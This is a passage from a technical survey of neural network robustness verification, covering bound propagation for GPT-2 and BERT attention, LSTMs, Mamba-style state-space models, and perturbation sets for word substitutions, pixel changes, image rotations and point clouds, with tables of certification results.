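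In a full block, the exact softmax step takes about 0.0002 seconds per image, but computing the bounds it needs on scores, values and later layers takes about a second. The total is 1.13 seconds, compared with 0.11 for plain CROWN. The bounds outside the softmax step are also now the main source of error. In a tiny diagnostic example, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured a remaining gap of 0.205, of which 0.157 came from bounding the values separately from the weights and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. Their networks all have a single block and no layer normalisation, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a deep transformer.

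### Attention heads in GPT-2

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to determine what the parts of a network do, often by studying them on individual inputs. For example, they might find that an attention head attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues ask whether such an observation holds for all inputs near the original one. They mainly test whether a head still gives its largest weight to the same token when each entry of every embedding can change by up to ε.

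Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this test needs only bounds on the differences between scores, not on softmax itself. To bound the scores, Zhang and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which allow products and powers of the shared error terms. In the example above, q = ε₁ + ε₂ and k = ε₁ − ε₂, so the product is ε₁² − ε₂². Both error terms lie between −1 and 1, so their squares lie between 0 and 1, and the exact range of the product is [−1, 1]. The best upper bound from the planes was 4.

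The table gives the share of cases in which each method reports that the most-attended token cannot change. The attack column shows the share in which random sampling and gradient attacks failed to change it.

| Network and layer | ε | Polynomial zonotopes | CROWN | IBP | Not broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer (width 8), first | 0.02 | 85.0% | 72.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
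| BERT-tiny (width 128), second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 (width 768), first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 (width 768), second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium (width 1,024), second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

CROWN does better than IBP on the two small networks and worse on GPT-2. This is because this version of IBP multiplies the query and key weight matrices together and bounds the score as a quadratic function of the input, instead of working neuron by neuron. CROWN bounds the product of each pair of query and key entries separately. Suppose a head has the query (x₁, x₁) and the key (x₂, −x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The score is x₁x₂ − x₁x₂ = 0. Merging the matrices first cancels the two terms and gives exactly 0, whereas bounding each product with its own plane gives an upper bound no lower than 2.

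In general, the quadratic part of the error is

ε² · Σ_d ‖w_d‖₁‖u_d‖₁ for CROWN, and ε² · Σ_m Σ_n |Σ_d w_dm u_dn| for the merged form,

where w_d and u_d are the weight vectors that produce entry d of the query and the key. By the triangle inequality, the second is never larger than the first. CROWN treats the linear part of the score more precisely, which is enough to win on small networks. On GPT-2 the quadratic part dominates. The number of entries per head can't be the whole explanation, since BERT-tiny's heads also have 64. But GPT-2's weight vectors are six times as long, and the quadratic error grows faster with that length than the linear part does. Zhang and colleagues also blame softmax for CROWN's collapse in the second layer, but that can't explain the first layer, whose scores come before any softmax. The reversal is therefore no general argument for IBP. CROWN could probably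 gain the same cancellation by starting from the merged matrices.

The method can distinguish heads that look alike on single inputs. Earlier interpretability work had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated tokens. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, at ε = 0.0005, the method proved that one head's most-attended token stayed the same on every prompt, but could prove this for the other head on only one prompt. At ε = 0.002, it could certify neither head.

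Only the first-layer results could count as proofs. To reach later layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation plus an error term. They estimate the error from 30 sampled points and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, attacks broke two supposed certificates for GPT-2's output, so the team raised the factor to 2. Attacks then found no counterexamples in 450 tests, which is encouraging but doesn't bound the error at unsampled points. Zhang and colleagues also derive a strict bound on the error, but on a four-layer toy network it was at least 75 times as large as the scaled estimate, so using it would probably leave few certificates.

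The same caveat applies to what the paper calls end-to-end verification of GPT-2, in which the predicted next token must stay the same. The reported success rates on 50 prompts are 98% at ε = 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002, but these results are not certificates for the whole model. For a different property, the share of attention that certain tokens receive, the paper reports certifying 95.4% of cases in the first layer, even though attacks found violations in all but 89.0%. A sound method cannot certify cases where an attack has found a violation, so either the two figures measure different things or there is an error.

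### What has been proved for whole transformers

The largest strict results described here are for sentiment classifiers. Liu and colleagues certified six-layer networks of width 512 and a four-layer TinyBERT against changes to one word's embedding. DeepT certified narrower networks with up to 12 layers. Larger perturbation sets limit verification to smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues used α-CROWN on BERT-tiny with all eight tokens of each sentence perturbed, and certified eight of ten sentences at ε = 0.002. To run α-CROWN, they had to replace the network's GELU activations with a similar function, which lowered its accuracy on their test sentences from 100% to 90%.

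Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that current verifiers do not scale to a full language model, and verify GPT-2 one layer at a time. They study the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a language model in a form people can interpret, and prove upper bounds on how far such an imitation can differ from the original. The original is either a block's feed-forward network or the vectors at that layer, so the verifier never has to bound attention.

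They also need a set of possible inputs for each layer. Bounds propagated from the prompt would be too loose, so they run a sample of altered prompts through GPT-2 and enclose the resulting vectors. This set can miss vectors that other prompts produce. They propose to fix this by showing that each block's output set fits inside the next block's input set, which would join the separate proofs into one. For the imitation at GPT-2's layer 6, the input set was still about five times too small for that.

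GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even the small open models in Ladner and Althoff's other experiments have one to two billion parameters, and deployed systems are often far larger and accept prompts of many thousands of tokens. Language models also generate text one token at a time, so a proof that the next token stays the same would cover only the first step of an answer.

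### Why a ball in embedding space is a poor model of a changed prompt

Nearly all these results let embeddings move within a small ball or box. A small change to an image's pixel values gives another image, but in text the only vectors that can occur are the embeddings of actual tokens, which are far apart. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances among the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny. The two closest tokens are 0.030 apart in ℓ∞ distance, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. A box of radius 0.002 around a token therefore contains no other token, so a certificate at that radius covers only the original sentence.

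A larger box can reach a synonym, but it also contains a vast number of vectors that match no text. The network may give a wrong answer at one of these vectors and still be right for every real sentence, so a failed proof is weak evidence that it makes mistakes on real prompts. No box of any size around the original embeddings covers a prompt with a word added or removed, because the number of tokens changes.

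Checking every prompt directly is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A more useful perturbation set contains specific substitutions, such as a list of synonyms for each word. A later section describes how to build one.

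(Embedding balls do fit some threats. An attacker who can feed vectors straight into the model isn't limited to real tokens, and transformers for sound or images take continuous inputs anyway.)

The robustness property may be false for realistic changes to a prompt. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token in 21% of cases. A different token is not necessarily a mistake, but no verifier could prove that the prediction stays the same for those prompts, however tight its bounds.

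## Recurrent networks and state-space models

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and stores what it has read in a state of fixed size. The simplest kind, the vanilla recurrent network, updates its state h by

h_t = φ(W h_(t−1) + U x_t + b),

where x_t is the input at step t (a frame) and φ is ReLU or tanh. The weights W, U and b are the same at every step.

### Unrolling the recurrence

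For a sequence of known length T, we can write out the update T times to get a graph without cycles, a chain of T layers that share their weights and each receive a new frame. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) runs backward bound propagation on this graph, from the last step to the first. This produces a coefficient vector A_t for each frame, so if every frame can change by up to ε, concretisation adds ε(‖A₁‖_q + … + ‖A_T‖_q).

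As with depth in an ordinary network, doubling the sequence length roughly quadruples the computation. The error also grows. Suppose each step's relaxation adds an error e, and the recurrence multiplies existing errors by g. After T steps the total is e(1 + g + … + g^(T−1)). With g = 0.5 it never exceeds 2e, but with g = 1.2 it reaches 59e after 14 steps. In a real network, e also grows as the ranges widen.

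Ko and colleagues cut MNIST images into frames and let every pixel change. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii for networks with 32 hidden units.

| Frames | Vanilla, certified | Vanilla, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

The attack needs about the same perturbation at every length, so the longer networks don't seem to be more fragile. But the certified radius falls by half or more, and the ratio of the attack perturbation to the certified radius rises from about 13 to more than 30.

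Branch and bound can recover some of this loss. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) splits neurons at zero, starting with the earliest time steps because a tighter range at step 1 also tightens the ranges at every later step. The paper reports verifying more samples than bound propagation alone.

### The products in an LSTM cell

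An LSTM keeps a second state c, and sigmoid gates control what it stores, forgets and outputs. With f_t, i_t, o_t and g_t all affine functions of x_t and h_(t−1), the update is

c_t = σ(f_t)·c_(t−1) + σ(i_t)·tanh(g_t)

h_t = σ(o_t)·tanh(c_t),

where all products are entry by entry. Each unit therefore needs three relaxed products per step, two of the form σ(x)·tanh(y) and one of the form σ(x)·y. Relaxing the sigmoid, the tanh and their product in turn would add three errors, so the main LSTM verifiers bound σ(x)·tanh(y) directly between two planes. The surface is neither convex nor concave, and the best planes have no simple formula.

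POPQORN uses gradient descent to find the planes that bound each product, which is slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 LSTM examples took about four hours with 4 frames and a day with 14.

Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN* (2021), use zonotopes. As in DeepZ, the planes are parallel, and the new error term is half the distance between them. For tanh alone, they use two lines with the slope of the chord, which touch the curve from above and below. On [−2, 2], the error term is 0.28, compared with 0.82 in DeepZ. For the products, they derive formulas case by case, so they don't need a search. However, a smaller error term isn't always better. Their upper line reaches 1.25 at z = 2, although tanh never exceeds 1, while DeepZ's lines keep the exact range.

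The published rule is also mistaken because it omits the midpoint between the two planes, which should be part of the new zonotope's centre. In the paper's worked example, one output is 1 + tanh(z) with z in [1, 5], so its true values lie between 1.76 and 2.00, but the example gives the range [0.99, 1.37]. If the software has the same omission, its certificates are unsound.

The verifier PROVER, from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), finds a lower plane for each product.

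1. Sample 100 points from the rectangle of possible inputs (x, y).
2. Use a linear program to find the plane that stays below the surface at those points and is closest to it in total.
3. Find where the surface dips furthest below the plane, and lower the plane by that amount.
4. Repeat with samples from each of the four triangles into which the diagonals cut the rectangle. This gives five candidate planes.
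5. Mix the five planes, and tune the weights by gradient descent for the property in question.

Step 3 makes the plane sound. The largest dip must be at a corner of the rectangle, or at a point on an edge or inside where the difference between the surface and the plane has zero slope. Ryou and colleagues derive equations for all such points, so checking these few points proves that the plane is sound. Step 5 preserves soundness, as mixing the McCormick planes does. In Ryou and colleagues' one-cell example, verification requires a positive margin. The single closest planes prove only that the margin is at least −0.11, while the tuned mixture proves that it is at least 0.01.

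Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, criticise PROVER for choosing the upper and lower planes separately. They minimise a combination of the volume between the planes and a measure of surface area. But both quantities split into one term for the upper plane and one for the lower, so optimising the planes together gives the same result as optimising them separately. The real change is the surface-area term, which favours flatter planes. They report better results than earlier verifiers on images, speech and film reviews.

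### What the LSTM verifiers certified

Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN with POPQORN when only one frame, word or character could change. The values are average certified radii, with average times in brackets.

| Task | Network | POPQORN | Cert-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 frame | LSTM | 0.0152 (47 min) | 0.0187 (2.7 min) |
| MNIST, 7 frames | LSTM | 0.0054 (25 h) | 0.0056 (1.5 h) |
| Film reviews, about 22 words | Vanilla | 0.0091 (22 h) | 0.0207 (40 min) |
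| Film reviews, about 22 words | LSTM | – | 0.0080 (41 h) |
| Web addresses, about 48 characters | LSTM | – | 0.0097 (6.8 days) |

Even if all of Cert-RNN's certificates are valid, its advantage in radius on LSTMs almost disappears at seven frames, and its times become impractical for ordinary sentences. (*RNN-Guard* (2023) builds on the same zonotopes to defend against attackers who change every frame.)

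Ryou and colleagues let all pixels change by 0.01 and tested 100 correctly classified MNIST images per network.

| Frames | LSTM layers | Certified, closest planes | Certified, tuned mixture | Time with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43 s |
| 7 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32 s |

Tuning prevents the loss from extra layers but not from extra frames. When only the first frame could change, PROVER took 348 seconds per example with tuning and 65 without, while POPQORN took 2,160.

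PROVER was also the first verifier to certify speech classifiers, including the audio preprocessing. On a task with 35 spoken words, it certified 75% of recordings against noise 110 decibels below the signal and 46% against noise 100 decibels below, or about one hundred-thousandth of the signal's amplitude.

### Why intervals suit Mamba

A state-space model replaces the nonlinear update with a linear one,

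h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t,

and puts its nonlinear operations between the recurrent layers. In selective models such as Mamba, the network computes A_t and B_t from the input. If A_t is diagonal, each entry of the state, or channel, has its own recurrence h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + u_t. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, ask when IBP, which takes the same amount of computation for every new token, remains informative however long the input gets.

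Take h_t = 0.5h_(t−1) + x_t with h₀ = 0 and each x_t in [−ε, ε]. The interval's radius is ε, then 1.5ε, then 1.75ε, and it never reaches 2ε. All these intervals are exact, because the input that always equals ε attains the upper end at every step. In general, if a_t is not negative, the largest state at one step comes from the largest state at the step before. Intervals therefore add no error over time. Mamba satisfies this condition, as does minGRU, a simplified gated network, because their a_t always lie between 0 and 1. (A single channel with negative a_t is exact too. Negative entries cause trouble when a matrix mixes channels.)

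This exactness takes the intervals for a_t and u_t as given, and computing those can lose a great deal. A minGRU channel has the form

h_t = (1 − s_t)h_(t−1) + s_t v_t,

where the gate s_t is a sigmoid. Suppose the state and v_t are both 1 and s_t can be anywhere in [0.2, 0.4]. The state then stays at exactly 1. Intervals treat 1 − s_t and s_t as independent, so after one step they give [0.8, 1.2], and in the long run [0.5, 2]. On naturally trained models, Xie and Alanwar found that IBP overstated the effect of tiny perturbations by a factor of 508 to 178,000. But this factor hardly rose at all as the context before the document grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

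### When the state rotates

Some state-space models have complex numbers on the diagonal of A. Multiplying by a complex number scales the state and rotates it in the plane, and a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it. Xie and Alanwar give the example

h_t = 0.6·(p + q, q − p) + (x_t/2, x_t/2),

where (p, q) is the previous state. The update turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks its length to 85%, so old inputs fade away. Interval arithmetic, however, adds the radii of p and q in both entries, and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 is greater than 1. The box's radius is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which grows without limit.

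Rotation doesn't change a disk's shape, so if we bound the state by a disk, its radius shrinks to 85% of its previous value at every step before the new input adds 0.71ε.

| Step | True maximum of first entry | Box radius | Disk radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5ε | 0.5ε | 0.71ε |
| 10 | 2.51ε | 13.0ε | 3.77ε |
| 50 | 3.03ε | 22,700ε | 4.67ε |

The disk is too large because it allows each input to push the state in any direction, whereas a real number x_t can push it only back and forth along one line. However, the disk's radius is at most π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the smallest circle with the same centre that encloses all reachable states. The disk's radius is the sum of the lengths of all pushes. In any given direction, each push contributes its length times |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the push and that direction. The average of |cos θ| over all directions is 2/π, so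 in at least one direction the true state can reach 2/π of the disk's radius. This limit holds for any number of steps, but the argument requires the rotation to be independent of the input. For selective models with complex entries, Xie and Alanwar show that no constant limits the overestimate.

They tested two trained models with complex diagonals at ε = 10⁻⁸. With 1,024 tokens of context, the box bounds overflowed on almost every document. With the same weights, disk bounds certified 89% and 93.5% of the documents, even in the limit of infinite context.

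### Gated cells, and what decides the outcome

In a gated or vanilla recurrent network, tanh stops the box from growing without bound, but the box can still become useless. If tanh is applied to the right-hand side of the rotating example, the true state still stays within a few multiples of ε. But for any ε above zero, the box grows until its radius roughly satisfies r = tanh(1.2r), which gives r ≈ 0.66. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM that behaves the same way.

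Their trained LSTMs and GRUs (a related gated network) showed the same pattern when only one token could change. For a token 16 steps before the end, the median radius IBP certified was at most 0.012% of the radius for the last token. From 128 steps on, IBP certified nothing. At 64 steps, CROWN still certified at least a tenth of the last token's radius on every document tested, but each bound took almost three minutes. On Mamba, IBP certified a radius 10 to 18 times larger for a token 1,024 steps away than for the last one, because distant tokens matter less.

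An architecture's family is a poor guide to how easily it can be verified. Mamba and the complex-diagonal models are both state-space models, but interval bounds work well for Mamba and fail for the complex-diagonal models. Intervals also work well for minGRU, which is derived from gated networks. Whether the shape of the bounds fits the recurrence can matter more than the family. The evidence comes from small models, with two layers of width 64, so it remains an open question how far this holds in large pretrained models.

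### Certificates for contexts of any length

In the first example, a state in [−2ε, 2ε] can never leave that interval. Such a set is called an invariant, and it can be used instead of unrolling the network. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) had already used invariants to reduce recurrent networks to feedforward ones, but Xie and Alanwar point out that the paper's method fixes the number of steps in advance.

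Xie and Alanwar consider a document preceded by any number of copies of some text, where every token in each copy and in the document can vary. For Mamba and minGRU, the intervals that bound the state converge to a limit with a closed-form expression as the number of copies grows. These limiting intervals become the inputs of the next layer. One certificate covers only the limit of infinitely many copies, while a second encloses the states after every number of copies, including zero. The time to compute either certificate does not depend on the context length.

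The second certificate is much harder to obtain. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the first succeeded on 84 to 93.5% of documents for naturally trained models with non-negative diagonals, and the second on at most 0.5%.

Certified training helps, but ordinary IBP training can reduce its loss by slowing channels down, without making the model any more robust to long contexts. For example, if a channel has a_t = 0.99999 and its inputs have weight 0.00001 and range over [−1, 1], its radius is only 0.005 after a 512-token training document but 1 after an unlimited context. Xie and Alanwar add the second certificate to the training loss and cap the length of each channel's memory.

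They trained each model with three random seeds on film reviews in which words could be replaced by near-synonyms. With the added loss and a cap of 512 tokens, minGRU reached 83.7% ordinary accuracy. It had certificates for every number of copies on 72.2% of documents, 2.8 points fewer than with no context. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its accuracy fell below 78% on two of the three seeds. Its accuracy fell by 9.9 points on average, with a 95% interval from a 28.6-point drop to an 8.8-point gain, so three seeds are too few to estimate the typical drop precisely. When trained on the infinite limit instead, Mamba lost 2.2 points of accuracy and kept at least 80% of its certificates in that limit.

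Some of this robustness comes from the capped models losing information about the document. After 4,096 neutral tokens, they retained no detectable trace of it. The any-length guarantee also depends on which tokens the context can contain. The method certified 85.5% of documents for Mamba and 75.7% for minGRU when the context could only repeat one token, but none when it could be any sequence drawn from a fixed set of 8 or 64 tokens.

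### A bound for every input to Mamba

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, bound how far apart two runs of a Mamba channel can drift, whatever the inputs. They write the update as a weighted average,

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + (1 − a_t)c_t, with a_t = exp(−λΔ_t),

where the network computes the timescale Δ_t and the target c_t from the input. This keeps the link between the two weights that intervals lost in the minGRU example. If the timescales of the two runs differ by at most a factor e^ρ, then a_t changes by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t). A slow channel forgets old errors slowly, but it also takes in new ones slowly, and by the same factor. From a common start, the states therefore differ at every length by at most

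η + 2M(e^ρ − 1),

where η is the largest difference between the targets and M limits the size of the targets and the starting state. With η = 0, M = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0201. Humphries and Midgley construct runs that come arbitrarily close to a difference of 0.01, so no bound from the same quantities could be much more than twice as tight.

An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues measures the change in the timescale Δ_t by subtraction. It grows linearly with sequence length unless Δ_t has a positive lower limit. For a small model trained on stock-market orders with Mamba's usual timescale function, the certified lower limit was about 10⁻²¹, too small to help. After 5,000 steps, a bound of the earlier type was about 20,000 times as large as the new one. In a second model, which kept the timescale within a fixed range, the earlier type was tighter than the new one for at most the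 first 8 steps.

Neither bound is yet useful for a complete Mamba block. The new bound was still 300,000 to 3 million times larger than the changes that attacks found, mostly because it assumes the worst case at every stage of the block. It also requires a_t to be a real number between 0 and 1, which excludes Mamba-3, a newer version with complex-valued states.

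## Perturbations of text, sound, geometry and graphs

A robustness certificate covers only the inputs in its perturbation set. A box around the input values models noise in a photograph reasonably well, but it poorly models a tilted camera, a rephrased sentence or a missing line in a power grid. Each of these changes needs its own perturbation set, in a form that bounding methods can use.

Backward bound propagation uses the perturbation set only in concretisation, which needs the maximum of a linear function over the set, or an upper bound on it, so the set can be discrete or irregularly shaped. But a linear function that stays below a limit at two points also stays below it everywhere between them. Without splitting, a certificate from linear bounds therefore covers the set's whole convex hull, including points that correspond to no real input. If the network's output is wrong at any of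 those points, the proof fails.

### Replacing words with synonyms

A small ball around a word's embedding usually contains no other word (see the section on transformers). Instead of using such a ball, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word a list of up to eight substitutes with similar vectors, and used a language model to remove those that fit the sentence badly. Every word in a film review could change at once, so the median review in the IMDB dataset has 10³¹ possible versions.

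For each word, they compute the smallest box that contains the vectors φ(w) of all its allowed versions w. In coordinate j, the box runs from

lⱼ = min over w of φ(w)ⱼ to uⱼ = max over w of φ(w)ⱼ.

IBP then carries the boxes through the network.

Suppose a word and its two substitutes have the vectors (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them is the input box of the running example. All three words have x₁ = x₂, so z₂ = x₁ − x₂ is always 0 and y is at most 2. But the box also contains (1, −1), which combines one word's first coordinate with another's second and gives z₂ = 2. IBP's upper bound on y over the box is 4, as before.

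*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) avoids this error in the first layer by passing each allowed version through that layer separately before taking the minimum and maximum. In the example, this gives z₂ = 0 and the exact bound y ≤ 2. Jia and colleagues add a small learned layer that transforms each word's vector before they compute the box, so training can move the substitutes into positions that a box fits well. Without that layer, they couldn't train a convolutional network to certify more than 52.2% of their development examples.

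The table gives their results when every word can change. The first four rows are for film reviews, and the last is for SNLI, where the network judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Network and training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional, with random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |
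| LSTM, certified training | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Bag of words (SNLI), certified training | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Certified training lowered the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. The networks were small, and the method did not work on larger ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result on the language model BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

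The lists of substitutes also have to make sense. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words linked by chains of substitutes as one word, but this would have merged 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allowed only one substitution at each position, always for the word in the original text.

### Boxes around whole sentences

Substitution lists cannot add or remove words. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes a different approach, which embeds a whole sentence and a sample of altered versions, then encloses the resulting vectors in a box or another simple shape. The alterations can affect characters, words or the whole sentence.

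The safeNLP benchmark, part of the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses boxes of this kind in 30 dimensions. A fixed encoder turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are the input to a small classifier. The verifier bounds only the classifier, which is easier than verifying a transformer, but the proof does not cover the encoder. The encoder may map an unsampled paraphrase to a point outside the box, or a sentence with a different meaning to a point inside it. *NLP Verification* calls this mismatch between vector regions and actual sentences the embedding gap, and proposes ways to measure and report its effects.

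### Limits on the number of changes

A box cannot express a rule such as "at most two words may change". If it contains every sentence with two changed words, it also contains the sentence with all words changed. Huang and colleagues use a simplex instead, which is the convex hull of the original sentence x₀ and one further point for each possible substitution. If a substitution moves the sentence's vector by d, and up to δ substitutions are allowed, the corresponding corner is x₀ + δd. For δ = 2, a sentence with two changes lies halfway between two corners:

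x₀ + d₁ + d₂ = (x₀ + 2d₁)/2 + (x₀ + 2d₂)/2.

The corners do not correspond to any text, because each moves one word twice the distance to its substitute. The simplex therefore becomes looser as δ grows.

Huang and colleagues also checked every permitted change, which took up to 1.4 million runs for a sentence with three typos. A network trained against attacks classified 74.9% of the test sentences correctly under attack, but only 25.8% correctly under every permitted change. A network with certified training scored 73.1% on both measures.

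The exact maximum of a linear function is easy to find without a simplex. It is the function's value on the original input plus the δ largest gains, where each position's gain comes from the substitute that raises the function most.

### A few pixels with any values

The same rule works for an attacker who can change up to k pixels of an image to any values. A 784-pixel digit image has 2.4 trillion possible choices of five pixels, but for k = 5 concretisation needs only the five largest gains. In the running example, suppose the original input is (0, 0) and one of the two inputs may move anywhere in [−1, 1]. Then z₁ and z₂ range over [−1, 1], and their upper lines are (z + 1)/2. This gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. The bound of 2 is exact because the network outputs 2 at (1, 0).

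The bounds become loose when more pixels can change, because each hidden neuron's range is computed for the k pixels that are worst for that neuron, whereas a real attacker must choose one set of pixels for the whole network. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the problem by where the changed pixels are. Each case assumes that at least l of the k changed pixels lie in a set S. To bound a linear function, the method takes the l largest gains within S and then the k − l largest gains among all remaining pixels.

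If the bound fails, FocusBranch can replace S with smaller sets that together cover every choice of l pixels from S. For example, every pair of pixels from {1, 3, 7, 8} is in {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} or {3, 7, 8}. Once S has only l pixels, the method creates a new case for each further pixel that could change. If the bound still fails when all k pixels are fixed, FocusBranch sends the case to a mixed integer solver, which makes the method complete. Before it starts, FocusBranch samples some cases to estimate which value of l will give the fastest proof.

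Deng and colleagues tested eleven small networks that classify digits and clothing, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. They left out misclassified images and those on which an attack had already succeeded. With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 641 of the 740 remaining images, while the best earlier tool verified 375. With six, FocusBranch verified 367 of 646. Some of the improvement comes from bounding many cases at once on the GPU, which the earlier tool cannot do. On a larger network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine images against three changed pixels, in about 13 minutes each.

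### Rotated images

When an image rotates, each new pixel takes its value from a point in the old image. That point usually lies between four pixels, and bilinear interpolation mixes their values according to distance. A verifier could compute an interval for every pixel and treat the result as ordinary noise, but the intervals would not capture that all pixels depend on the same angle.

Bounding each pixel separately loses the relationship between pixel values. Suppose one white pixel on a black background moves right by a fraction φ of a pixel. Its old position fades to 1 − φ and the position to its right brightens to φ, so the two values always add to 1. Separate intervals allow both pixels to be black or both white, so the sum can be anywhere from 0 to 2. If the verifier instead keeps each pixel as a linear function of φ, the sum is exactly 1.

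Real pixel values are not linear in the angle, so *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) bounds each pixel between two lines. Its system, DeepG, finds each line much as LinSyn and PROVER do. It fits a line to sampled values with a linear program, bounds the largest violation between the samples, and shifts the line by that amount. For the lower line, the violation is how far the line rises above the pixel's true value. On a short piece of the angle range, the violation is at most its value at the midpoint plus half the width of the piece times a limit on how steeply the violation can change. DeepG keeps dividing the worst piece until the bound is precise enough.

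In the DeepG example, one pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44 over five sampled angles between 0 and 45 degrees. With φ in radians, the line through the lowest samples is 1.07 − 0.9φ. DeepG finds that this line exceeds the pixel's value by at most 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10 to get the sound bound 0.97 − 0.9φ. The backward pass treats these lines like one more layer and ends with a function of the angle alone.

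DeepG bounds the whole calculation from angle to pixel at once. For small translations, it certified 90% of images, whereas relaxing the products and sums one by one certified 14%, and interval bounds certified none. The next table compares DeepG with interval bounds on larger changes and excludes misclassified images.

| Change | Dataset | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° either way | MNIST | 7.1% | 87.8% |
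| Translation up to 2 pixels in each direction | MNIST | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Rotation up to 10° either way | CIFAR-10 | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| Rotation up to 2° with shearing up to 2% | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 54.2% |

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, rewrote DeepG for graphics processors. The line that fits the samples best must touch at least one of them, because otherwise it could move closer to all of them. Their version, Super-DeepG, therefore tries every sample in parallel instead of solving a linear program. To bound the excess, it divides the range into equal pieces and checks them all at once. On MNIST with rotations up to 30°, both versions certified 98 of 100 images, but the time per image fell from 211 to 0.4 seconds. (DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, so the hardware explains part of the difference.)

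This speed makes it practical to split a range of angles into many small pieces and verify each one, which helped more than better bounds on large pieces. With pieces of 6°, Super-DeepG certified 86 of the MNIST images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the single lines with bent ones, and its method certified 91 with pieces of the same size. Super-DeepG certified 98 with pieces of 1°, still using single lines.

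Plain intervals can also work with very small pieces. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, introduced a verifier, FGV, that is fast enough to use during training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for it, FGV certified 63% of images against rotations up to 10°, about the same as Super-DeepG and in about the same time. On a network without that training, FGV never exceeded 23%, even with ten million pieces per image, while Super-DeepG certified 65% with 20. (In exact arithmetic, ever smaller pieces should eventually certify every robust image, so rounding errors may explain why FGV stopped improving.)

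### Point clouds and moving cameras

Laser scanners describe an object as a point cloud, an unordered list of positions in space. Rotating it is simpler than rotating an image because no interpolation is involved. Each coordinate is a smooth function of the angle. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, use this in their verifier, 3DCertify. For a rotation around the vertical axis, the new first coordinate of a point (x, y, z) is

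x cos θ − y sin θ = x − yθ + R,

where the error R is θ²/2 times a second derivative. Interval arithmetic bounds R, and no sampling is necessary. For the point (1, 1, 1) and angles up to 90° either way, R lies in [−2.47, 1.23], which is useless. For angles up to 1° either way, it lies in [−0.00016, 0].

With pieces of 2° along each axis, 3DCertify certified the following shares of correctly classified objects, each with 64 points.

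| Rotation | Intervals | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60° around one axis | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| Up to 5° around two axes | 6.5% | 89.1% |
| Up to 5° around three axes | 0.0% | 58.7% |

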